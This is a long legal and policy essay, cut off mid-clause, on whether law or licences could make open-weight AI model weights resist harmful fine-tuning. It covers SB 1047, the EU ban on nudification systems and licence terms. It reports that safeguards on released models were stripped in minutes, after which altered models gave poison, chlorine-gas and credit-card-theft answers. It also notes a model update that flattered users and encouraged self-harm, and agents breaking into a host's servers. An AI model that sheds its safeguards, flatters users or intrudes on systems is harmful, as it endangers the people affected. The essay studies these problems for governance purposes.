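# Legal and contractual conditions for open-weight AI models that resist harmful repurposing

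## Open weights, harmful adaptation and the legal tools available

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Meta, Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek have released such models, and people use them to build products, study how AI systems work and process sensitive data without sending it to another company. The same access lets people modify a model so that it helps with tasks it would otherwise refuse, such as writing malware. Legal doctrine and the technical control a developer gives up by publishing weights both affect whether a statute, liability rule or licence could require those weights to resist such changes.

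### Weights and fine-tuning

A language model uses a very long calculation to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. The weights are the numbers in that calculation, and a large model has billions of them. Training software, not a programmer, sets their values by adjusting them over an enormous set of examples until the outputs serve the developer's objective. *AI Model Weights*, part of a report by the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, therefore treats the weights as determining a model's behaviour.

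Open-weight models are not necessarily open source. As The Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026) explains, open source in the traditional sense also gives people the materials to study and rebuild a system, and the freedom to use and share it. Many open-weight releases omit the training data and code, and some carry restrictions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives the example of Meta's Llama models. Anyone can download their weights, but the licence limits what they may do with them.

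Fine-tuning means training a finished model on additional data to adapt it to a particular task. A developer might fine-tune a general model on clinical records so that it drafts medical notes, or on text in a language that the original training data barely covered. This takes far less money, computing power and skill than training a leading model from scratch, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers can also merge a model with a second one, delete some of its parameters or edit selected weights directly. A model produced by fine-tuning or any of these other methods is a derivative. Harmful adaptation means using such methods to make a model perform a harmful task that it would otherwise refuse or fail at.

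People who fine-tune a model can also weaken its safeguards by accident. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, cites research in which fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets weakened a model's safety training. A legal rule against weakening safeguards would therefore have to specify whether it covers people who do so unintentionally.

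Open-weight models are no longer far behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. The previous gap was six to ten months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Chinese developers have released most of the capable open models, such as Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, as Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. An American or European rule about release would therefore have to reach companies based elsewhere, or the websites that distribute their models.

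### What the developer loses at release

The developer of a closed model, or a company working with it, runs the model on computers it controls, so it can screen requests, block dangerous answers and close accounts. In 2026, for example, Anthropic found people using its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development. It banned and reported the accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

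Someone who downloads an open-weight model runs it on their own hardware or on rented machines, so their requests never pass through the developer. The developer has no account to close and usually doesn't know what they are doing. It can publish a content filter alongside the weights, which helps honest users avoid accidents, but anyone can switch the filter off.

Developers who release a model's weights also lose the ability to recall it. They can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and went back to the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model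 that people were downloading from the hosting site Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month when the paper was written.

Taking the files down still has some value. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* lists it among the available measures because it slows a model's spread, even though it cannot reverse the release. It will stop many casual users but few determined ones, who can find a copy elsewhere. The French company Mistral once released a model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central point from which anyone could withdraw it. The largest models tend to run in commercial data centres, and NTIA notes that this affects how well takedown requests work.

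Closed models can be misused too. Users trick them with carefully worded prompts, and customers have overridden safeguards through the fine-tuning services that some developers sell. But the developer of a closed model can watch for this and respond, whereas after an open release the only protection that still applies to every copy is whatever the developer built into the weights.

### Refusal and missing capability

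The most common way for a developer to build protection into a model's weights is to train the model to refuse harmful requests. People rate its answers or write examples of good ones, and further training makes it more likely to decline a request for, say, a nerve agent recipe. The information needed to answer may still be in the weights, in which case a modifier can undo the refusal without teaching the model any chemistry. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research by Jain and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning typically adds only a thin "wrapper" over what a model can already do, so a little more fine-tuning brings the hidden capability back.

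The alternative is to produce a model that lacks the capability. O'Brien and colleagues removed text on dangerous biology from the training data before training. The resulting models withstood hostile fine-tuning for much longer than models whose developers had added protection afterwards, because a modifier had to supply the missing knowledge instead of uncovering it. However, when the researchers put the dangerous information into the prompt, as a search tool might, the models could use it. It is also unclear how to apply the method to computer security, where defending a network requires much of the same knowledge as attacking one.

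Some developers have tried a middle course called unlearning, where they train a finished model to lose a specific capability. According to Tse and colleagues, this has so far tended to hide the knowledge more than remove it.

Refusal training would satisfy a statute that required only "safeguards", but a modifier can often strip it out cheaply. A statute that required the model to lack the harmful capability would offer more protection, but it would also take that capability away from researchers and defenders who have good reasons to want it. Tamper resistance is the degree to which safeguards survive deliberate attempts to remove them. Engineers measure it with a tampering evaluation, in which they modify the model as a hostile user would and then test what it can do. It has been a research goal since at least 2023, when Henderson and colleagues proposed "self-destructing models", but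 there is no finished technique for an agreed legal standard to adopt.

### How common stripped models are

The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* reports tests that the Financial Times and Alice, an AI security company, ran in May 2026 on models whose safeguards other people had removed. The Financial Times also removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 itself, in less than ten minutes, using publicly available software and no specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions about poisons that the original had refused to discuss. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 produced code for stealing credit card details, responded to a question about releasing chlorine gas in a crowded room and wrote stories describing child sexual abuse.

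The maker of the software told the newspaper that people had used it to create more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. Both figures are his own, and he has an interest in showing that his tool is popular. Other counts also suggest that the practice is widespread. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report from the US broadcaster NPR, found over 6,000 models on Hugging Face whose safeguards had been stripped by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. CBS News later searched for the same method and found more than 8,000 listings.

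These numbers measure supply rather than harmful use, since one person may download the same model many times, and many downloaders may want it for fiction, pornography, security research or curiosity. The tests showed that altered models would answer dangerous questions, but not that the answers gave criminals anything new. Whether they did is a question of marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what people can already do with other models and tools. Considering marginal risk helps avoid blaming open weights for information that any search engine returns, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a series of releases that each add a little risk can together increase it greatly.

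The best evidence of actual harm concerns images. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) reports that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for producing AI-generated child sexual abuse material. There is less public evidence for text models, and it is largely anecdotal. NPR's examples include a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" model, and a user of a cybercrime forum who recommended safeguard-removal software to someone planning scam calls.

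Defenders also use models without refusals. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate because the safeguards on leading closed models misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack. A rule banning every model without refusals would also have applied to Hugging Face.

### Who is in the chain

A hypothetical case helps distinguish the people a law might address. A company trains a language model and publishes the weights. Someone using a pseudonym fine-tunes it until it no longer refuses to write malicious code, then uploads the result to a website that hosts models for public download. A criminal group downloads this version and uses it to write ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The group attacks a hospital, which has to turn patients away.

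The company is the original developer, the pseudonymous uploader is the modifier, the website is the host and the criminal group is the deployer. The hospital is the victim and has no agreement with any of them. One party may hold several of these roles. For example, a software firm that fine-tunes a model for medical notes and sells the service to hospitals is both modifier and deployer, and it may have weakened the model's safeguards without noticing.

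The party most to blame is likely to be the hardest for the hospital to find. The criminals may be abroad, and whoever modified the model may be anonymous. The original developer has a known address and the money to pay damages, but it did not write the ransomware and may have tried to prevent it. The host could have deleted the altered model if it had known what the model was for. Casper and colleagues observe that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed many times in different countries, which makes it harder to say who is accountable. Tse and colleagues leave open how responsibility should be allocated.

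### Licences, liability and statutory conditions

A licence is permission with conditions attached. The company in the example could let anyone use its weights provided that they do not remove the safeguards, do not use the model for crime and pass the same terms on to the next recipient. Lawyers call this a behavioural-use licence. A developer can write one without waiting for a legislature, but NTIA describes such restrictions as hard to enforce. The licence also gives the hospital no obvious rights, because the hospital is not a party to it.

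Liability means having to pay for harm after it has happened. The hospital would sue, perhaps arguing that the company was careless to publish weights that were so easy to alter. The company would reply that the modifier and the criminals caused the damage. The outcome could depend largely on whether the fine-tuning was a substantial modification, meaning a change so large that the law treats the modifier as the maker of a new or altered product. Each law sets its own test for that. Liability can influence conduct in advance, because companies try to avoid paying damages, but it doesn't specify exactly what they must do.

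A statutory condition is a rule that a developer must meet before or at release, whether or not anyone has suffered harm. *United States*, Tam's survey of American AI safety law, describes several duties on the developers of the most advanced models. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. These laws show that a legislature can regulate developers before harm occurs, but none of the duties in Tam's survey requires a developer to prove that a model's weights will withstand hostile modification.

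### Three positions

One position would require the original developer to show that its weights resist harmful adaptation before publishing them, because nobody controls every copy after release. Another relies on licences that bind each recipient to leave the safeguards in place and to impose the same obligation on others. The third holds modifiers, hosts and deployers responsible for what they do with the weights. Its supporters can cite *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026), which criticises policy proposals for too often assuming that one company can govern everything downstream. A July 2026 industry letter also urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights.

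The disagreement is partly about values, such as how much freedom to give up for protection, but much of it is about questions that evidence can help answer. Could the company in the example have published useful weights that the modifier would have failed to alter? Could an investigator work out which base model the ransomware authors had used, and who had changed it? Could a regulator check that the company, the host and the people who downloaded the model were meeting their obligations, when copies sit on private machines? And if the hospital sued, what would a judge have to decide about fault, defect, causation and the force of a licence before anyone had to pay?

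## The case for a legal duty to release only weights that resist harmful adaptation

By the time the hospital in the earlier example could identify anyone to sue, many people might already have copies of the altered model. Supporters of a duty on the original developer therefore want the law to apply before publication, while one company still controls the weights.

### Why the original developer

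A developer can publish private weights later but cannot take published ones back. Tse and colleagues treat this asymmetry as a defining feature of open-weight risk management. If a rule delays a model that turns out to be harmless, people who wanted to use it lose some time, but if it allows the release of one that turns out to be dangerous, the danger lasts as long as anyone keeps the files. The safeguards in those files also have to withstand removal methods that nobody has invented yet.

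Supporters also argue that the developer is better placed to act than a regulator, because one decision before release affects every future copy. After release, a regulator would have to find and stop each modifier separately, and missing one may be enough for a harmful version to spread. Tse and colleagues sort potential misusers by their resources, from ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools to organisations with as much money and computing power as the developer. An ordinary user doesn't need the skill to strip a model's safeguards, because a professional team can do it once and publish the result.

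This argument implies that a safeguard that defeats amateurs but not professionals may protect very little, because once one person removes it, everyone can use the result. Supporters can reply that the largest models take substantial computing power and expertise to fine-tune and run. Tse and colleagues note that this concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. Making safeguards harder to remove could then exclude many people who would otherwise try. The reply is weaker for small models and image generators that run on a home computer.

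Another argument is that victims need prevention as well as a remedy. Michael McNamara, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on a ban on "nudification" apps, said that people who discovered a fake intimate image of themselves had for too long been left to seek a remedy afterwards. "Now we are stopping it at source," he said, according to TechCentral.ie's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, argued that removing content after the harm is done is not enough, in a statement quoted in the Romanian report *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală*.

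Both were talking about sexual imagery, but their reasoning also applies to other harms that money cannot undo. Anthropic worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. The threat of a lawsuit would offer little protection against an attack on that scale, and no developer could pay for the damage.

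A statute could also change competitors' incentives. A developer that spends money or gives up some capability to make its weights resist harmful adaptation bears the whole burden, while most of the benefit goes to others. Its rivals can skip the work and publish sooner. A rule that applied to every developer would remove that disadvantage, but only among the companies it could reach.

### Three versions of the duty

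People who agree on all this may still want different laws. The most ambitious is a duty to build in resistance, requiring developers to make safeguards that survive attempts to remove them. Under a strict version, the company in the ransomware example would breach this duty as soon as the modifier succeeded. If the law required only reasonable effort, the company would be in breach only if it had left out measures that a careful developer would have taken. Since no available technique reliably stops a determined modifier, a developer could comply with this softer version and still publish a model whose safeguards someone removes in an afternoon.

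A testing duty is less demanding. The developer must run a tampering evaluation before publication and record what the altered model can do, but may publish whatever the result. Developers can comply with this duty, and it gives regulators and defenders some warning. However, it would not have stopped the company from releasing the model that became ransomware software.

Under a withholding duty, a developer must not release a model's weights if the altered model is too dangerous. The duty depends on a test, and somebody has to set the pass mark. A model can pass because its safeguards hold or because it lacks dangerous capabilities. For example, a small model that cannot write working malware would pass even without safeguards.

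Strictly speaking, a withholding duty limits the worst-case harm a released model could do and lets the developer decide how to stay within that limit. For the most capable models, however, the developer may be able to do so only by keeping the weights private. Opponents would call that a ban on the best open models, and their objection would be reasonable for as long as no one knows how to make such models resist harmful adaptation.

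### California's SB 1047

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which combined elements of all three duties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, but it remains a useful template because it dealt with derivatives directly. It covered models whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million.

The developer of a covered model would have had to take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards against "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The ransomware attack on a single hospital would probably not have met this definition.

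The bill's duty of care covered derivatives as well as the original model. The original developer's duty extended to a fine-tuned copy unless the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million, in which case the modifier had made a new covered model and took on the duties itself. Removing refusals costs almost nothing by comparison, so in practice the original developer's duty covered nearly every model whose safeguards someone else had removed.

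SB 1047 also required developers to take reasonable care to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that people could accurately trace critical harms to the model or derivative that caused them. A developer of open weights might have tried to meet this requirement with an identifying mark that survives fine-tuning. The bill's shutdown requirement was less demanding because it covered only copies the developer controlled.

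Because the bill required reasonable care, a developer that had used the best available methods could have argued that it complied even if a modifier later defeated them. But the bill also barred release if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. A developer could therefore have done everything current techniques allow and still have had to keep its weights private. Newsom objected mainly that the bill singled out models by size and cost, when smaller ones used in sensitive settings might be just as dangerous. A legislature could answer that objection by changing which models are covered, while keeping the duty.

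### The EU ban on sexual imagery

The European Union's AI Act now contains a binding rule in a much narrower field. It prohibits certain systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, added the ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

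Article 5(1) of the AI Act, as consolidated in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), prohibits placing on the market, putting into service or using AI systems that fall under points (ba) and (bb). Point (ba) covers realistic images, video, audio and similar material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows that person engaged in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material, except where national law provides a defence.

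Read on their own, those points might outlaw almost every capable image generator, since someone can usually get one to produce such a picture. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), in *Addition to the AI Act*, a policy brief from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, welcomed the planned ban but warned legislators to keep it from covering legitimate uses and to design liability carefully. In the final text, Article 5(1a) narrows the ban and sets separate conditions for providers and deployers. A provider is, roughly, whoever develops a system and supplies it under their own name.

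A provider breaks the ban if its system is intended to generate the material, as with an app sold for undressing people in photographs. The provider of such an app could stay within the law only by reliably obtaining the consent of the person in the picture, and nobody can lawfully consent to child sexual abuse material.

General-purpose image models fall under a different test. A regulator would have to establish all of the following:

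- The system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functions make the prohibited output a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".
- That outcome arises "without requiring significant technical modification".
- The system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards" that reliably prevent the output and correct misuse that people observe or report.

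The ability to produce the material is therefore not enough to break the ban, according to *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a briefing from the Irish law firm William Fry. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for the purpose of generating that material, not by generating it accidentally.

Before the measure's final adoption, Sadia Berdaï of Luxembourg's data protection authority described it as "not a strict prohibition" and said it concerned a system's purpose and use, not the technology itself (reported in Soares, 2026, *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear*). Her description fits the rule for purpose-built apps well, but the test for general-purpose systems does concern the technology, because it depends on how the provider designed and protected the system.

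### What "significant technical modification" excludes

Suppose a company publishes an image generator it trained to decline requests for sexual images of real people. Somebody fine-tunes it for an hour, and it complies. Whether the company has broken the law may depend on whether the fine-tuning was a "significant technical modification".

The Act's list of definitions doesn't include the phrase. It does define "substantial modification", but the definition relies on the assessment that high-risk systems undergo, so it poorly fits an image generator that was never assessed.

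On one reading, a change is significant if it takes substantial effort. Removing safeguards in a few minutes with free software would not count, because it takes little skill or money, so the company would need safeguards that could withstand it. On another reading, significance depends on how much the change alters the system. Fine-tuning would count however easy it was, because it alters the weights themselves, so the company would be responsible only for what people could do with the model as published.

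The preamble to the amending law helps somewhat. Its numbered recitals explain the legislature's reasons. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that recitals are not binding by themselves, but that regulators and judges use them to interpret the articles. Recital 12 requires providers to take account of reasonably foreseeable circumvention of their safeguards, but it adds the same qualification, "without significant technical modification". Providers are clearly responsible for circumvention by a cleverly worded prompt, but clearly not for extensive retraining with a large collection of new images.

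Quick, automated removal falls between the two. The word "foreseeable" supports holding providers responsible for it, since a developer would struggle to claim surprise when Hugging Face hosts thousands of altered models. But the limit must exclude something, and changes to a model's weights are the most natural candidate. The wording probably favours the developer slightly, though a regulator could reasonably argue the opposite.

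Switching off a detachable filter takes no expertise and leaves the weights unchanged, so it would be odd to call this a significant technical modification. A developer that relies on such a filter may therefore be in a weaker legal position than one that builds protection into the weights, even if a skilled modifier could defeat both.

### What counts as an adequate safeguard

Recital 12 gives examples of acceptable measures, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering outputs, restricting use and detecting abuse. Many of these depend on software or staff that a downloader can leave behind, though data cleaning and refusal training affect the weights themselves. Usage restrictions can accompany the weights as licence terms, but William Fry infers from the list that a provider relying on contractual terms alone would struggle to show that its safeguards were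 adequate.

Under the recital, preventive measures must be reasonable for the specific system. They are adequate if they align with the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. This is less strict than the article, which calls for safeguards that "reliably prevent" the output. Because adequacy depends on the state of the art, the duty could grow without any change in the law. Refusal training might be enough today, but if researchers produced a dependable way to make safeguards survive fine-tuning, a regulator could argue that the state of the art had advanced.

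The text expressly accounts for open releases only in the provider's duty to respond after a safeguard has failed. If somebody reports that users have circumvented a safeguard, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given its release and distribution strategy, and the recital gives open-source releases as an example. The legislature evidently recognised that a developer cannot repair copies it doesn't hold. The passage on prevention doesn't mention release strategy. A regulator could argue from this difference that open developers must do more before release because they can do so little afterwards. A developer would answer that preventive measures, too, need only be reasonable for the system in question.

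The ban doesn't expressly require providers to test anything, but the word "demonstrably" makes it difficult to comply without testing. William Fry advises providers to keep a documented assessment of whether the prohibited output is foreseeable, along with evidence of their safeguards and how they tested them. Testing safeguards against child sexual abuse material is a problem because a test that defeats them would produce illegal content. Recital 13 recognises that national law may provide a defence for evaluation and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave) done to check compliance with the ban.

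### Whether the ban reaches bare weights

Article 5 applies to AI systems, and weights are part of a model. The Act distinguishes the two, defining a general-purpose AI system as one "based on" a general-purpose AI model and describing a downstream provider as one that integrates a model into a system. Article 2(6), which exempts work done solely for scientific research, mentions "AI systems or AI models". The drafters evidently named models when they meant to include them, and they did not name models in Article 5.

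On this reading, a company that uploads only a file of weights has not placed an AI system on the market. The first person to combine the file with an interface and offer the result to the public would be the provider and would need adequate safeguards. The duty would then fall later in the supply chain than McNamara's phrase "at source" suggests.

The gap may not be so wide. The Act defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. Developers often publish weights with the code needed to run them, and that package looks much more like a system than the weights alone. Recital 12 also lists open-source releases among the ways of distributing an AI system, which would make little sense if open releases always fell outside the ban. A developer that offers the same model through its own website is the provider of that service, but this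 doesn't settle the status of the downloadable file.

If a release does count as a system, publishing it under an open-source licence would remove many of the developer's duties under the Act, but not the ban in Article 5. Article 2(12) excludes systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act unless they are high-risk or fall under Article 5 or Article 50, which deals with transparency. Whether a system falls under Article 5 depends on its purpose and safeguards, so the developer has to apply the safeguards test before it knows whether the exclusion protects it. A developer whose licence restricts how people may use the weights may not be able to claim the exclusion at all, if a court decides that such a licence is not free and open-source.

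The ban is also better at reaching companies than the anonymous modifiers its supporters worry about most. The Act defines making a system available on the market as supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. A company that gives away weights to promote its business would normally meet that definition, but a hobbyist who uploads an altered model under a pseudonym might not. Article 2(10) also removes the obligations of people who use AI systems for purely personal purposes, and William Fry concludes that national criminal law largely governs their conduct.

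### Draft guidelines and enforcement

The Commission published draft guidelines on the new prohibitions the day the prohibitions took effect. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the public can comment until 8 January 2027. The draft explains how the bans apply and supplements the Commission's February 2025 guidance on prohibited practices, which predates the bans. For open-weight developers, the final version will be most useful if it clarifies when a published model counts as a system and whether routine safeguard removal is a significant modification. The draft can still change on both points, so the article and its recitals are the firmer basis for judging what the law requires.

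National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement. People can complain to them or go directly to court, according to The Brussels Times. In June, Soares reported that many national authorities still lacked the legal powers to enforce the ban, so its effect may vary between countries at first.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A start-up with a turnover of €2 million would therefore face a fine of at most €140,000, which is meaningful for a small firm but tiny compared with the harm that a widely copied image generator could do.

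The Commission began with distribution. Under a separate law, the Digital Services Act, it asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they were limiting the spread of nudification apps. Ordinary users find finished products on these services, and none of the four mainly hosts model weights.

### The EU code of practice

Developers of general-purpose models can also sign a voluntary EU code of practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act's separate rules on such models. The code's strictest part applies to models with "systemic risk", a legal category for the most capable ones. Tse and colleagues report that developers of these models must evaluate them, carry out adversarial testing, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, even if they publish the weights under an open licence.

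Under the code's safety and security chapter, signatories commit to safeguards that are robust enough under adversarial pressure, as well as to testing. The chapter lists fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking, the use of prompts to get around safeguards, as examples of such pressure. Signatories also commit to release a model only if they judge the systemic risk acceptable. What counts as robust enough depends partly on how the developer distributes the model, because a company that sells access to a closed model can restrict or refuse fine-tuning, while one that publishes weights has to assume that anyone may try to fine-tune them.

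The code therefore addresses hostile modification more explicitly than the ban on sexual imagery does, and it covers a much wider range of harms. However, it does not specify how much fine-tuning safeguards must withstand, and the developer makes the initial judgement about its own model. A modifier who changes a model significantly enough also becomes a provider, under a test based on computing power.

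### Anthropic's call for mandatory testing

In July 2026, during a dispute over whether US companies should be allowed to use Chinese open-weight models, Anthropic called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. It rejected a ban on open weights and described open models without dangerous capabilities as a public good. Critics had accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business, and it does have a commercial interest in how governments treat open models because it sells closed ones.

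Anthropic wants testers to examine models before release for cyber and biological risks, and for alignment risks, which arise when a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. It welcomed industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. It accepted that open weights may carry more risk, but argued that testing should establish whether they do and whether developers can reduce it.

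Anthropic called for testing, but it did not propose that weights must withstand tampering or say what should happen to a model that performs badly. It also did not specify that testers should modify an open model before examining it. A legislature adopting the proposal would need to settle whether they should, because a test that relied only on ordinary prompts could measure refusals that someone modifying the model would simply remove.

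Anthropic also disputed the industry letter's claim, made in support of open weights, that broad access to AI capabilities helps defenders more than attackers. It thought the opposite was at least as likely in some fields, especially biology. Neither general claim is enough to establish whether a particular model is safe to publish, which is a fair argument for testing models individually. Anthropic acknowledged that testing would only be effective if it were global, and thought that China might cooperate on biological risks out of self-interest.

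### Release zones and GLM-5.3

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026 is more specific about tampering. Tse and colleagues argue that a developer should judge an open model by what a well-resourced actor could get from it through fine-tuning, rather than by how it behaves as released. They call worst-case evaluations under hostile fine-tuning necessary before release. They also want evaluators to consider other changes, such as merging models or deleting parameters, and to repeat the relevant tests whenever the developer materially changes the training data, the methods or the form of release.

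The results place a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for both the original model and potential altered versions, including uncensored ones. The developer may then publish the full weights. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with further precautions, so the developer restricts access or releases the model in stages. In the red zone, the developer suspends or postpones the release until it has re-evaluated the model. If a model moves into the red zone after publication, the framework can only shift the response to hosts, defenders and others, because the weights are already public.

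A model with weak safeguards can still reach the green zone if altered versions of it would do little harm. Tse and colleagues recommend several ways to make safeguards last, but the zones require no particular level of tamper resistance. The zones amount to a self-imposed duty on developers to withhold weights.

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, citing the risk that people could use the model for harm as well as good. The company first let vetted security partners evaluate it in controlled settings, then widened access and offered it through an online service. It published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations and release preparations. Staging can give defenders time to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. But a staged release does not show that GLM-5.3's safeguards resist removal, and like any other developer, Z.AI could not recall the weights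 once it had published them.

The framework is a limited substitute for law because it is voluntary and a developer of open-weight models helped to write it. Its zones also depend on judgement, partly about how well a society could withstand the harm. The same model could therefore be acceptable in a country with strong cyber defences and unacceptable in one without them, but a developer cannot easily control which countries receive weights published on the internet.

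### Which texts demand resistance

The differences are easiest to see side by side.

| Text | Legal force | Must safeguards resist removal? | Must the developer test? | Must it withhold the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | None; vetoed in 2024 | Reasonable care required, including for most derivatives | Yes, for critical harms | Yes, if the risk is unreasonable |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(ba) and (bb) | Binding, for systems | Yes, but not against significant technical modification | Not expressly, though it needs evidence | Yes, if the system fails the legal test |
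| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Yes, to a sufficient but unspecified degree | Yes, including adversarial testing | Yes, if it judges the systemic risk unacceptable |
| Anthropic's proposal | None | No | Yes, but tampering is not specified | Not specified |
| Tse and colleagues' framework | Voluntary | Recommended, with no required level | Yes, under hostile fine-tuning | Yes in the red zone; restricted or staged release in the yellow |

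None of these texts specifies how strong an attack the safeguards must survive. SB 1047 came closest, though its $10 million threshold was mainly for another purpose. It determined when a fine-tuned model became the modifier's responsibility, so the original developer had to take reasonable care over derivatives that cost less. Nobody has shown that a developer can protect a highly capable model against an attacker with $10 million to spend. A legislature that wanted a workable resistance duty would have to choose a lower budget, specify which methods testers may use and which harmful tasks count, and defend those choices to people whom a slightly better-funded attack could hurt.

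## The case for licence terms, and whether they bind

A developer can release its weights under a licence that requires users to leave the model's safeguards in place, without waiting for a legislature to set the attack budget those safeguards must withstand. The same terms can apply in countries whose governments have no plans to regulate open models, and the developer can revise them with each release.

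A licence can also explicitly forbid fine-tuning that removes refusals, whereas under the EU ban on sexual imagery, providers have to guess what counts as a "significant technical modification". If everyone who shares the model must pass on the same terms, the obligation could in theory apply to people the developer never deals with.

Developers have used this argument with governments. According to Henderson and Lemley's *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), when NTIA asked about the risks of open models, Meta answered partly by citing its acceptable use policy for Llama 2, which banned specific high-risk uses. NTIA itself raised the possibility of an agency reviewing and approving licences before developers release weights. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which grew out of an April 2024 workshop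 with GitHub, includes a responsible AI licence among its 15 measures.

### What existing licences require

Open and Responsible AI Licences (OpenRAIL) combine free access to a model with a list of banned uses. The version released with the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, for example, banned using the model for medical advice. Meta, Google and NVIDIA have written their own terms. The table compares versions published between 2022 and 2025.

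| Licence | Removing safeguards | Passing terms on | Naming the base model | Remote restriction | Termination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CreativeML OpenRAIL-M (2022) | No specific ban | Yes, including the banned uses | No, but existing notices must stay | Developer reserves the right | No general clause |
| Llama 3.3 (2024) | Banned | Yes | Yes, at the start of the derivative's name | None | On breach, with a duty to delete |
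| Gemma terms (2024) | Bans attempts to circumvent safety filters | Yes, including the banned uses | In an accompanying notice | Google reserves the right | On breach, with a duty to delete |
| NVIDIA Open Model License (2025) | Allowed only with a similar replacement | Yes | In an accompanying notice | None | Automatic if someone removes a guardrail without replacing it |

NVIDIA's clause deals with safeguard removal most directly. A hospital software firm could replace the original guardrail with one that suits clinical work, but it would lose its rights if it removed the guardrail without adding a similar one. The parties could still disagree about what counts as similar. Under Google's wording, someone who modifies the model might argue that refusals trained into the weights are not a "safety filter".

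The right to restrict a model remotely would work only against versions that run on the developer's own service or a cooperating company's.

Some of these terms have changed. The Llama 2 licence banned using the model or its outputs to improve other language models. Henderson and Lemley note that Meta lifted that restriction with Llama 3.1 and instead required developers of derivatives to start their models' names with "Llama". Google released Gemma 4 in 2026 under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence with no list of banned uses, though earlier Gemma models keep the older terms.

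Permissive licences, such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, allow almost any use as long as people keep the licence text and certain notices. They were already the norm before Google's change. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorted the licences of 605,367 models on Hugging Face and found that 62.8% were permissive and 19.0% were written specifically for machine learning.

### A promise by the recipient and a warranty by the developer

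A recipient's promise to leave the safeguards alone covers the recipient's own conduct, whereas a developer's warranty that the safeguards resist removal is a commitment about its product. The developer might have to pay if the warranty turns out to be wrong. All four licences in the table place obligations on the recipient, but none contains such a warranty, and each supplies the model "as is".

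Developers have good reason to avoid such a warranty. They receive no payment that would cover the risk, and they have no reliable way to prevent removal. A licence containing both commitments might read as follows:

> 1. You may copy, modify and share the weights only while you comply with clauses 2 and 3.
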